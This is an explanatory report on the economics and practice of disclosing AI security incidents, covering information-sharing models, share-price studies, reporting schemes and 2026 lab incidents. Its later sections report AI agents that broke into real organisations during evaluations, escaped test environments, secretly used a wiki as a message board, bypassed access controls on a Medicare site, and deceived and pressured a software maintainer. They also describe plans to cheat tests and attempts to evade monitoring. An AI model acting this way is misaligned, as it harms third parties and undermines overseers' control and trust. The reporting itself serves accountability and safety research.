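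Several participants from industry and government at the 2022 workshop said they would benefit from exchanging information regularly, but that no network for this existed and that bureaucracy, policy and culture made it difficult. By then, economists had spent about twenty years studying why firms fail to share information they would all like to have.

### The economics of sharing

In the late 1990s the US government began encouraging firms to form information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, asked whether members would in fact share. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security so as to minimise its expected cost:

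expected cost = probability of a breach × loss from a breach + own spending

A firm's spending on security makes a breach less likely. Another firm's spending also helps, to the extent that the other firm shares what it learns. In the simplest model, if firm B spends 8 units and shares half of what it learns, firm A gains as much protection as if it had spent another 4 units itself.

Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a breach would cost firm A 432 and firm B 250. Without sharing, A does best by spending 10 and B by spending 8. The table shows what happens if A can share a quarter of what it learns and B can share half. The costs are calculated from the paper's formulas.

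| Who shares | A's expected cost | B's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Both | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Only A | 16.0 | 10.5 |
| Only B | 12.0 | 13.0 |

Both firms do better if both share than if neither does. But each can lower its cost by keeping quiet while the other shares, A from 12.9 to 12.0 and B from 11.3 to 10.5.

This happens even though sharing costs nothing in the model, because Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out lost customers and gains to competitors. When A shares, B needs to spend less of its own money on security, and cuts its spending from 8 to about 6.3. B then has less to teach A, which has to spend about 6.9 itself where 6 would have been enough. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only stable outcome is for neither firm to share. A's cost is 16.0 whether or not it shares with a partner that doesn't, though, so the model gives it no reason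 to prefer silence, but even a slight risk of embarrassment would.

Forcing the firms to share would save them money, but they would still spend too little on security. In the example they would spend about 13.1 between them, while a total of about 14.9 would minimise their combined costs. They fall short because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. With some other assumptions, sharing even makes a breach slightly more likely, because the firms cut their own spending by more than the shared information makes up for. They are still better off overall because they save more on security than they lose from the added risk.

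Evidence from that period fits the pessimistic prediction. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Many of the companies may not have belonged to an ISAC, and Gordon and colleagues describe the available data as largely anecdotal.

They also worked out a payment scheme that would make firms share. Each member would pay for the other members' actual losses and receive a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. A firm would then care about a breach at another member as much as about its own. But the organisers would have to know each member's losses and risk of a breach, which is much of what firms are reluctant to reveal. Their other suggestions included subsidised insurance and regulation.

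Gal-Or and Ghose came to a more hopeful conclusion two years later by adding customers and prices. In their model, two firms with competing products each decide how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares more runs a greater risk that its breaches will leak out and drive customers away. But its information also makes customers more confident in the rival's security. The rival then has less need to cut its price, so the firm that shared can charge more too.

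Sharing can therefore benefit firms, and in this model the benefit is greater when their products are close substitutes, because a price war would hurt both firms more. Large firms also benefit more. If one firm publicly commits to sharing first, the other shares more than it otherwise would. Even so, the firms share less than would be best for society.

Some of this follows directly from the assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that sharing a little brings a firm a net gain and that sharing everything brings a net loss, so the firms share some information but not all of it. If sharing made customers less confident, the firms would share nothing. If shared information lowers the rival's cost per unit, the rival may cut its price after all, which weakens the case for sharing.

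The argument also holds only if customers know about the sharing and value it. A company buying access to a frontier model might ask whether the lab exchanges threat information with other labs. Someone buying shoes online probably doesn't know that the shop uses AI to detect fraud, and won't pay more because the shop told a competitor about an attack.

The same model helps explain why firms worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Firms in the model benefit partly from higher prices, and a group set up to discuss attacks could start discussing prices. Gal-Or and Ghose want the law to let firms coordinate how much security information they share but forbid them to coordinate prices. Avin and colleagues suggest having an independent third party do the testing or auditing, so that competitors needn't deal with each other directly.

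Antitrust law is a fairly weak reason for an ordinary firm to keep an attack secret, since a list of malicious inputs contains no prices. It is a more serious concern for the few frontier labs. If they agreed to delay their next models until all of them had fixed a shared flaw, they would be coordinating when to release competing products.

### Five firms and a cost of two

A simpler example with invented numbers shows what might change a firm's decision. Five firms each know about a different attack. A firm that shares its knowledge loses 2, in legal fees and embarrassment, and gives each of the other four a benefit of 1. If all five share, each receives 4 and loses 2, which leaves it 2 better off than if none had shared.

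| Other firms that share | Gain from sharing | Gain from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

A firm is better off by 2 if it stays silent, whatever the others do. All five therefore stay silent and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if all had shared. This happens even though no firm in the example is ignorant or dishonest.

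Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose the firms meet every month and agree to share until someone holds back, after which they all stop for good. Let δ be the probability, after each meeting, that the group will meet again. A firm that always shares can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). A firm that holds back gets 4 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ is at least 50%.

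That calculation assumes that the others notice when a firm holds back. In security they often won't, because a firm that hides an attack looks just like a firm that hasn't had one. If the others notice with probability q, then δ, the chance each time that the group will meet again, must be at least 1/(1 + q). That is 80% if they notice one time in four, and about 95% if they notice one time in 20. Even then, the firms share only if each expects the rest to do so, so a group that starts out silent can stay silent indefinitely.

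Academic researchers fit badly into an arrangement where firms exchange reports of their security problems. Another firm can respond with a report of its own, but a university seldom has a comparable production system, or attacks on one, to describe. It could offer free testing or careful analysis, but the firm would have to expect that help to be worth more than what it loses by speaking. A firm may therefore talk frankly to competitors in a closed meeting and still turn down a professor's request for an interview.

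Anonymity reduces what a firm loses by reporting. If 1.5 of the 2 comes from embarrassment and lawsuits, a firm that reports anonymously loses only 0.5. It would still do slightly better by staying silent, since the benefits go to the others. But a small reward, such as help in diagnosing the attack that is worth 1 to the firm, would now be enough to make reporting worthwhile. However, if reports are anonymous, nobody can tell which firms are holding back, and the threat to stop sharing loses its force. Avin and colleagues propose anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party, which could keep track of who contributes without telling the other members.

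A law can require firms to report security problems and fine those that don't. If the fine is 10, a firm will report when it thinks the chance of being caught is above 20%, because the expected fine then exceeds the 2 it saves by staying silent. Each of the five firms gains 2 when everyone complies, so each could sensibly support such a law even though none would share without it.

Even a firm that must report attacks to a regulator doesn't have to tell researchers about them, and the regulator may keep the reports secret. A law that covers only the attacks a firm knows about also gives it a reason not to look for them. The firm might find it easiest to comply by keeping no record of the queries to its model, since it would then detect no attacks that it had to report.

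## The case for disclosure, and what disclosure has led to

A firm that keeps quiet about an attack saves itself trouble, but its silence may harm others. Without firms' records, nobody can tell which threats are common enough to deserve the most money. Researchers seldom see real attacks, so they test defences on ones they have invented. And when one firm hides a mistake, other firms may well repeat it.

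*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, includes 24 cases from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (reports that a lab publishes with a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more cases anonymously. Anthropic probably dominates the list because it publishes more, and the list doesn't show whether its agents misbehave more often than other companies' agents. METR adds that public accounts often contain too little information to interpret.

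To find the cause of such an incident, investigators may need to know which tools the agent used and what it wrote in its chain of thought, the notes a model makes while working through a task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's notes revealed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. A company statement saying only that an agent "behaved unexpectedly" would omit these details.

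Real cases also change what researchers think they need to defend against. Apruzzese and colleagues could study how phishers blur and crop logos only because a security company let them see its uncertain cases.

Disclosure can keep firms from repeating each other's mistakes. To use invented numbers, suppose ten firms use the same faulty software, which gives each a 5% chance of an accident every month. If the first firm to find the fault warns the other nine at once instead of waiting six months, it prevents about 2.7 accidents on average (9 × 0.05 × 6).

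### The older debate about secrecy

Security specialists argued about secrecy long before AI. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy stole the whole system. "Security by obscurity", protecting a system by hiding how it works, is now a term of disapproval. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what people who work on AI can learn from this history.

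Advocates of disclosure concede that hiding how a system works can help a little, since an attacker must first find that out, but they object to relying on secrecy. A firm that relies on it may think it is safer than it is, and fewer outsiders will find its errors. Many software companies now invite reports of flaws and pay for them, whereas in earlier decades researchers more often faced legal threats.

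Hall and colleagues use anonymised data as a case study. Companies such as AOL and Netflix published user data, believing that nobody could identify the users. Researchers then identified some of them, and organisations now appear less willing to publish such data. The published attacks seem to have changed practice, but this case covers only one field and doesn't measure how much safer openness made anyone.

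The comparison with AI also has limits. If a developer publishes the measure that a model optimises, people can game it and make the system less useful, a problem for which Hall and colleagues see no good parallel in ordinary security. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, which may include private records. More people have a stake in an AI flaw than in an ordinary security flaw, and their interests may conflict, so Hall and colleagues advise against simply copying the older disclosure procedures.

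Kerckhoffs was writing about the design of ciphers, whose users can reveal the method because they keep a short key secret and can change it. A spam filter has no such key, but a firm can report an attack on its filter without publishing the filter's design.

### More attacks than defences

Researchers have published more ways to attack AI than to defend it. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 overviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In the 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate a ratio, the average was 2.15 to 1.

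Company secrecy could explain part of the imbalance between published attacks and published defences. Academics who break a company's model publish the result, but the company has little reason to describe how it then protected the model. If 80% of attacks and 40% of defences became public, a field with equal numbers of both would seem to have two attacks for every defence.

Zhang offers this only as a possible cause, and the evidence for it is thin, mainly one overview that was "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of model stealing. Most of Zhang's argument is about academic rewards. An attack needs to work only once to be worth publishing, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attackers.

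Security venues published 2.1 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues published only 1.12. Companies' secrecy should affect both kinds of venue, so the difference probably has more to do with the subjects and results that each prefers.

The overall ratio also depends heavily on which overviews Zhang chose. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. Across all 16 overviews, the ratio of attack papers to defence papers is 1.40, counting each paper once for every overview that cites it. Without the black-box overview, the ratio falls to 1.10. Leaving out only an overview of certified defences, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.92.

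### One testing company and four labs

Events in 2026 are a better test of the case for disclosure, because four frontier labs had the same problem at about the same time and disclosed it differently. All four used Irregular to test their models' hacking skills. Irregular is the security company whose staff helped write the 2026 agenda on AI security priorities.

In these tests, models had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and some broke into the systems of real organisations. In one test, the made-up company had the same name as a real website.

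The labs didn't notice the cases for months. Anthropic's earliest date from April, and Google's from May. The discovery began with a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July, in which its models had escaped from another test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic responded by searching its own records. It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the organisations that its models had broken into. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

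Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during its tests (OpenAI, 2026). In September, an Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant labs in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic, however, says it was the one that alerted Irregular.

| Lab | When it found out | When the public found out | How it became public |
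|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own records | 30 July | Anthropic's own report |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | OpenAI's own report |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | 5 or 6 August | Press report, confirmed by Meta |
| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | Press report, confirmed by Google |

The date of Meta's disclosure is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta confirmed its case after the news site The Information published the story on 6 August, but a US senator's letter dates the disclosure to 5 August.

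Seven weeks after Anthropic's report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three other companies, once The Wall Street Journal had reported the break-ins. Google had thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The company said it had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests.

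This case is the best evidence that critics of silence have. Anthropic says it searched because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the search found a fault that neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about. Irregular warned OpenAI only two days after Anthropic's notice, so OpenAI probably learned of its problem at Irregular because it had told the public about Hugging Face.

The case for telling the public about Irregular's fault is weaker. Irregular warned the labs privately, and said in September that it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier, so Google's silence doesn't seem to have left the fault unfixed. Concealment wasn't why the fault lasted from April to July either. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal it sooner.

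The separate announcements left the public with a confusing picture. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that four labs losing control of their models would be a story about the models' abilities, while one misconfigured test environment is a story about managing a supplier. The link between two of the cases was already public in August, when Irregular said that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, as the Shepparton News reported.

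But the supplier's mistake only partly explains what happened. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack after writing in its notes that the target was real. A newer one stopped when it reached that conclusion, and Google says its model did too. Other developers can learn from that difference only because the labs published more than the fact of a break-in.

### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI had told the public about the Hugging Face episode but not about another one. On 4 September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's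 AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet for weeks.

OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September the company released six reports under a new framework, described in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

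By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The cases dated from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four cases it added that week had all happened in June, and some of the delay in publishing them arose because OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September.

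The detail in these reports can help other developers. In one case, an agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The grading software marked some of the agent's answers as correct. Training a model on such grades could make it more likely to break in again. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had suggested a similar explanation for the Hugging Face incident, arguing that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it.

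However, these are mostly control incidents, with no attacker involved. A bank can learn little from them about how often criminals will try to poison its data. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, so the published cases don't show how common each kind is.

### The Medicare breach

In June one of OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the agent was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached personal details.

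The Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 November he presented the findings of a review, and his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, as The Queenslander reported in *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). The plans include "significant penalties", according to Information Age.

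OpenAI's delay may have hurt it more than its disclosure did. The crackdown followed OpenAI's admission, which a manager might read as a warning against disclosure, but Albanese was already pushing for AI safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). Laws planned for 2027 may also make companies report such breaches (The Straits Times, 2026, *Australia steps up response to AI*). The government would have less reason to want this requirement if OpenAI had told it in June.

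The breach also embarrassed the Australian authorities. Pearlman reports that it exposed gaps in the country's cyber defences, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. An earlier warning would have given officials about three more months to find and close the gaps.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The 19 published cases may be a small selection. In late September, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to get around monitoring or escape from isolated test environments (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*).

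That number includes failed attempts and tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The labs also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents.

Anthropic, for example, reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, two million runs would produce 30,000 attempts. Anthropic's search after the Hugging Face disclosure found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A figure such as "tens of thousands" can't help anyone rank threats without the number of runs, the conditions and the outcomes.

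### Two reports on the July test

In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. The institute counted 19 events in which models went beyond the test. In its summary, OpenAI attributed two of these to one of its own models and the rest to "another lab". Anthropic identified its own model, Claude Mythos 5, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

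The institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August and published an account the next day. That was far quicker than the disclosure of the Medicare breach, though the institute had the advantage of noticing the problem straight away.

The institute and Anthropic each published a further analysis in October. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer, although no harm resulted. Researchers then replayed the scenario to see what affected the model's behaviour.

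Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The company had been less harsh about the break-ins during Irregular's tests, which it attributed mainly to a faulty setup and to the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. The institute's results show that mistaking a real target for a simulated one can't fully explain the attacks in its own test, but they don't disprove the company's explanation of the Irregular break-ins, which were separate incidents.

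The institute also had reason to be embarrassed, because it hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, and it identified this as a possible contributing cause. Readers of both reports can check the developer's judgement of its model against the tester's, which they couldn't do for most of OpenAI's 19 cases.

### What disclosure cost the labs

Disclosure harms a firm only to the extent that the firm ends up worse off than if it had stayed silent. Trouble that follows a disclosure may come from the incident itself, and a firm that stays silent risks having someone else reveal the incident. Outsiders made the wiki episode public, and journalists were first to report the cases at Meta and Google. Nobody knows how many incidents have stayed secret.

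The clearest link between a disclosure and its consequences is a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August. The letter cites Meta's disclosure and questions the company's safeguards, containment and monitoring (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). But Meta might have received such a letter anyway, because The Information already had the story.

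In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, among other things. Both labs had published reports on their incidents, which may have given the commission ideas about what to request. But the commission later said that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony, so the labs that published reports were not its only targets.

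Disclosure has not clearly made companies more likely to be sued, either. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued several AI companies to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The defendants include Anthropic, which was the first to disclose its problem at Irregular, and Google, which was the last. The suit cites company leaders' own warnings about the technology.

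Lost business is harder to trace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Some customers may have left because of the disclosures in September and October. But Anthropic also released a leading model in November, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

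OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September until it had better safeguards. It did so because of how the models behaved, and it might have needed to pause even if it had published nothing.

### Share prices after a breach

Researchers have measured the cost of ordinary data breaches more carefully, using event studies. They estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved, given what the whole market did, and attribute the difference to the news:

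abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If the market rises by 1%, shares that usually follow it should also rise by about 1%. If they fall by 1% instead, the abnormal return is −2%.

Estimates of how breach announcements affect a firm's market value vary. The 2003 study by Campbell and others found a significant fall when a breach involved confidential data, but not for other breaches. In *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value*, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found an average loss of 2.1% within two days. In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a loss of about 0.6% on the day of the announcement, which soon stopped being statistically significant.

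A manager deciding whether to disclose an attack also has to weigh the risk that outsiders will discover it. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) found that share values fell by about 0.7% when firms disclosed an attack themselves, but by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack that a firm had withheld.

If the difference were due entirely to firms hiding the attacks, hiding one would pay only when the chance of exposure was below about 19% (0.7 ÷ 3.6). But Amir and colleagues conclude that firms tend to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have hurt them more even if disclosed. If promptly disclosing such an attack would have cost 2.5% (an invented figure), hiding it would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below about 69%.

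These results are hard to apply to frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public when they disclosed their incidents in the summer. Google and Meta are so large that ordinary movements in their share prices could hide the effect of a few break-ins.

### What defenders gained

Defenders gained something from several of these events, but not always because a lab had told the public.

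| What happened | Evidence that disclosure caused it | Could it have happened without publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic searched its records and found three incidents | Anthropic names OpenAI's disclosure as the reason | Yes, if OpenAI had warned Anthropic privately |
| Two organisations learned that Claude had broken into their systems | Anthropic contacted them after its search | Yes, once Anthropic had searched |
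| OpenAI learned of its problem at Irregular | Mainly the timing | Yes, through the same private warning |
| OpenAI blocked live internet access in training and evaluation, and monitored more of both | OpenAI gives its incidents as the reason | Yes, once OpenAI had noticed the incidents |

A private warning would have worked only if OpenAI had known whom to warn. Its models had reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, while Irregular's test environment had been left connected to the internet. OpenAI therefore had no obvious reason to suspect that Anthropic had a problem with Irregular. Publication can reach people the firm doesn't know are at risk. A private warning is enough when the firm already knows who is affected, as Anthropic did once it had found the break-ins.

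### Whether the fear of disclosure is proportionate

To find out whether firms fear disclosure too much, researchers would need to compare similar incidents that became public in different ways, or not at all. They would need to record each firm's lost customers, legal costs and dealings with regulators over the following year or two. Firms that had told nobody would need to take part in confidence, since without them the comparison would leave out every case in which silence worked.

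New reporting laws could help researchers measure how disclosure affects firms. If Australia requires reports only above a certain level of harm, researchers could compare incidents just above and just below that level, before and after the law takes effect. Because the incidents would be about equally serious, a difference in what happened to the firms would more likely be due to disclosure.

Researchers would also need to measure the benefits and the harm to others. After each disclosure, they could count how many firms searched their own systems because of it and how many found the same problem, and check whether attackers used the published information. Anthropic's report includes its reason for searching, the number of runs it checked and what it found. Google, Meta and OpenAI could publish the same facts about their own searches without describing how the break-ins worked.

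Managers are overestimating the danger of disclosure if firms that disclose an incident lose little more than similar firms that conceal one. If disclosing firms lose much more, the fear is reasonable, and firms will need protection or compensation before they disclose incidents.

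## Ways to report incidents without exposing the firm

A firm can avoid some of the harm of disclosing an incident by reporting it through one of several arrangements that keep the firm's name secret. Databases built from news reports don't need the firm's cooperation, and some new laws require firms to report incidents. University researchers get little from most of these sources.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who reads the reports | Protection for the firm | What university researchers get |
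|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Journalists and the public | Anyone | None | Everything, but with few technical details |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Any organisation | Members that MITRE accepts | MITRE removes identifying details | Little, unless they are members |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | Closed membership | What members choose to publish |
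| Sector ISACs | Member firms | Members, sometimes government | Confidentiality rules, often anonymity | Occasional public summaries |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | Official secrecy | No right to see the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's emergency office | Exemption from public-records requests | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |

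### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Its editors work from published reports, so a firm can't keep an incident out by refusing to comment. Anyone can download the whole collection.

Entries in the AI Incident Database often contain too little detail to explain what went wrong. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives the example of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car. One car may brake for no reason and another may misread a stop sign, but press reports often lack the technical details editors need to tell such cases apart. At the time of the paper, the database had more than 750 incidents, and a project to classify them by technical cause had covered 188. The project's classification scheme separates known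 causes from likely ones.

Journalists also rarely have the altered input that a researcher would need to study an attack. Firms could supply it, but *Position*, a paper by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, compared nine collections in June 2025 and found that only three took submissions directly.

### Exchange among companies

In October 2024, MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, opened a scheme that lets any organisation report AI security incidents directly to it. MITRE removes the identifying details, shares the rest with a trusted group and considers the submitter for membership of that group. Bieringer and colleagues knew of no other scheme focused on AI security. The membership rule rewards firms that contribute but does little for universities, which seldom have incidents to report.

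The labs have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, its members agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Gekker and colleagues credit the forum with "some coordination among a subset of leading AI companies", but also see gaps in who takes part, how deeply the forum deals with security and how routinely members share incidents.

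They would prefer a permanent organisation such as an ISAC, which they say works well in finance, energy and health care, though they give no measurements. In the summer of 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, described its development as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know of a completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported from the same event that he said the government wanted to "get that relationship right". The centre does not seem to have launched by early December.

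In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how its partners can voluntarily report incidents and flaws in AI systems, which protections apply and what the agency does with a report (CISA, 2025).

The US government has since started other bodies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle has begun to receive intelligence on flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. Much of this seems to concern flaws in ordinary software and attacks carried out with AI, so it isn't obvious which body would want a report from a firm whose own chatbot was compromised by a prompt injection.

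CISA, the agency that might run an AI-ISAC, has also lost influence. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described an August report that recommended CISA take the lead in protecting AI companies. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that by November CISA was missing from public discussions of the White House's new task force, and that experts thought the task force might struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

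Firms will say less if sharing exposes them to lawsuits, whatever body receives the reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share certain technical details of threats with each other or with the government. It is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Associations of infrastructure operators have asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). On 12 November, the AI task force discussed how to let operators report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but EconoTimes mentions no new protection.

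The Department of Homeland Security replaced an older council for infrastructure companies with ANCHOR-CI, whose charter omits the liability protection that the old council's members had valued most. Errol Weiss, security chief of the health-sector group Health-ISAC, said companies had counted on that protection to talk candidly about their weaknesses (Health-ISAC, *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*).

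### Laws that require reports

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office if their general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). But the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, so Article 73 may have little practical effect until then.

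Article 73 also applies only to incidents that cause harm. If an attacker plants a false instruction in an agent's memory and the firm removes it before it causes any, the firm doesn't have to report it, although researchers could learn as much from that case as from a successful attack.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is so narrow that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

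On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a looser commitment by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise to share alerts about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

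### Why existing records fit AI badly

Since 1999 the software industry has kept a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it. Bieringer and colleagues argue that simply adapting such records to attacks on AI is "doomed to fail".

A CVE entry typically describes a bug in one program, which outsiders can inspect and programmers can fix. But evasion works against almost any model that an attacker can send inputs to, so an entry recording that one more model is open to it would add little. A record of which attacks people carry out, and against what kind of system, would be more useful.

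The number of possible attacks also makes reporting difficult. Researchers know dozens or even hundreds of ways to compute a harmful change to an input, and an attack can take a new form with every query. A firm's engineers, lawyers and press office agree on a response to a serious software bug, but they could not do this for each malicious query. The custom of publishing a flaw once the supplier has fixed it also fails if nobody knows how to fix it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that firms collect malicious inputs and release them in batches, which would give suppliers time to prepare.

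The seriousness of an error can also depend on the product. A vision model that confuses red with green is dangerous in a car but nearly harmless at a supermarket checkout, where it might mistake one apple for another. Investigators may also never find the cause, because a weakness can come from the training data, another company's model or faulty code.

"Doomed to fail" is too strong, however. Pustozerova and colleagues, who include several of the same people, list CVE numbers for flaws in AI agents, such as one in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. The supplier can change such a product even if the language model inside it remains open to prompt injection. A CVE entry can therefore record the product's flaw, but it contains little about how an attacker used that flaw or whether the same attack would work elsewhere.

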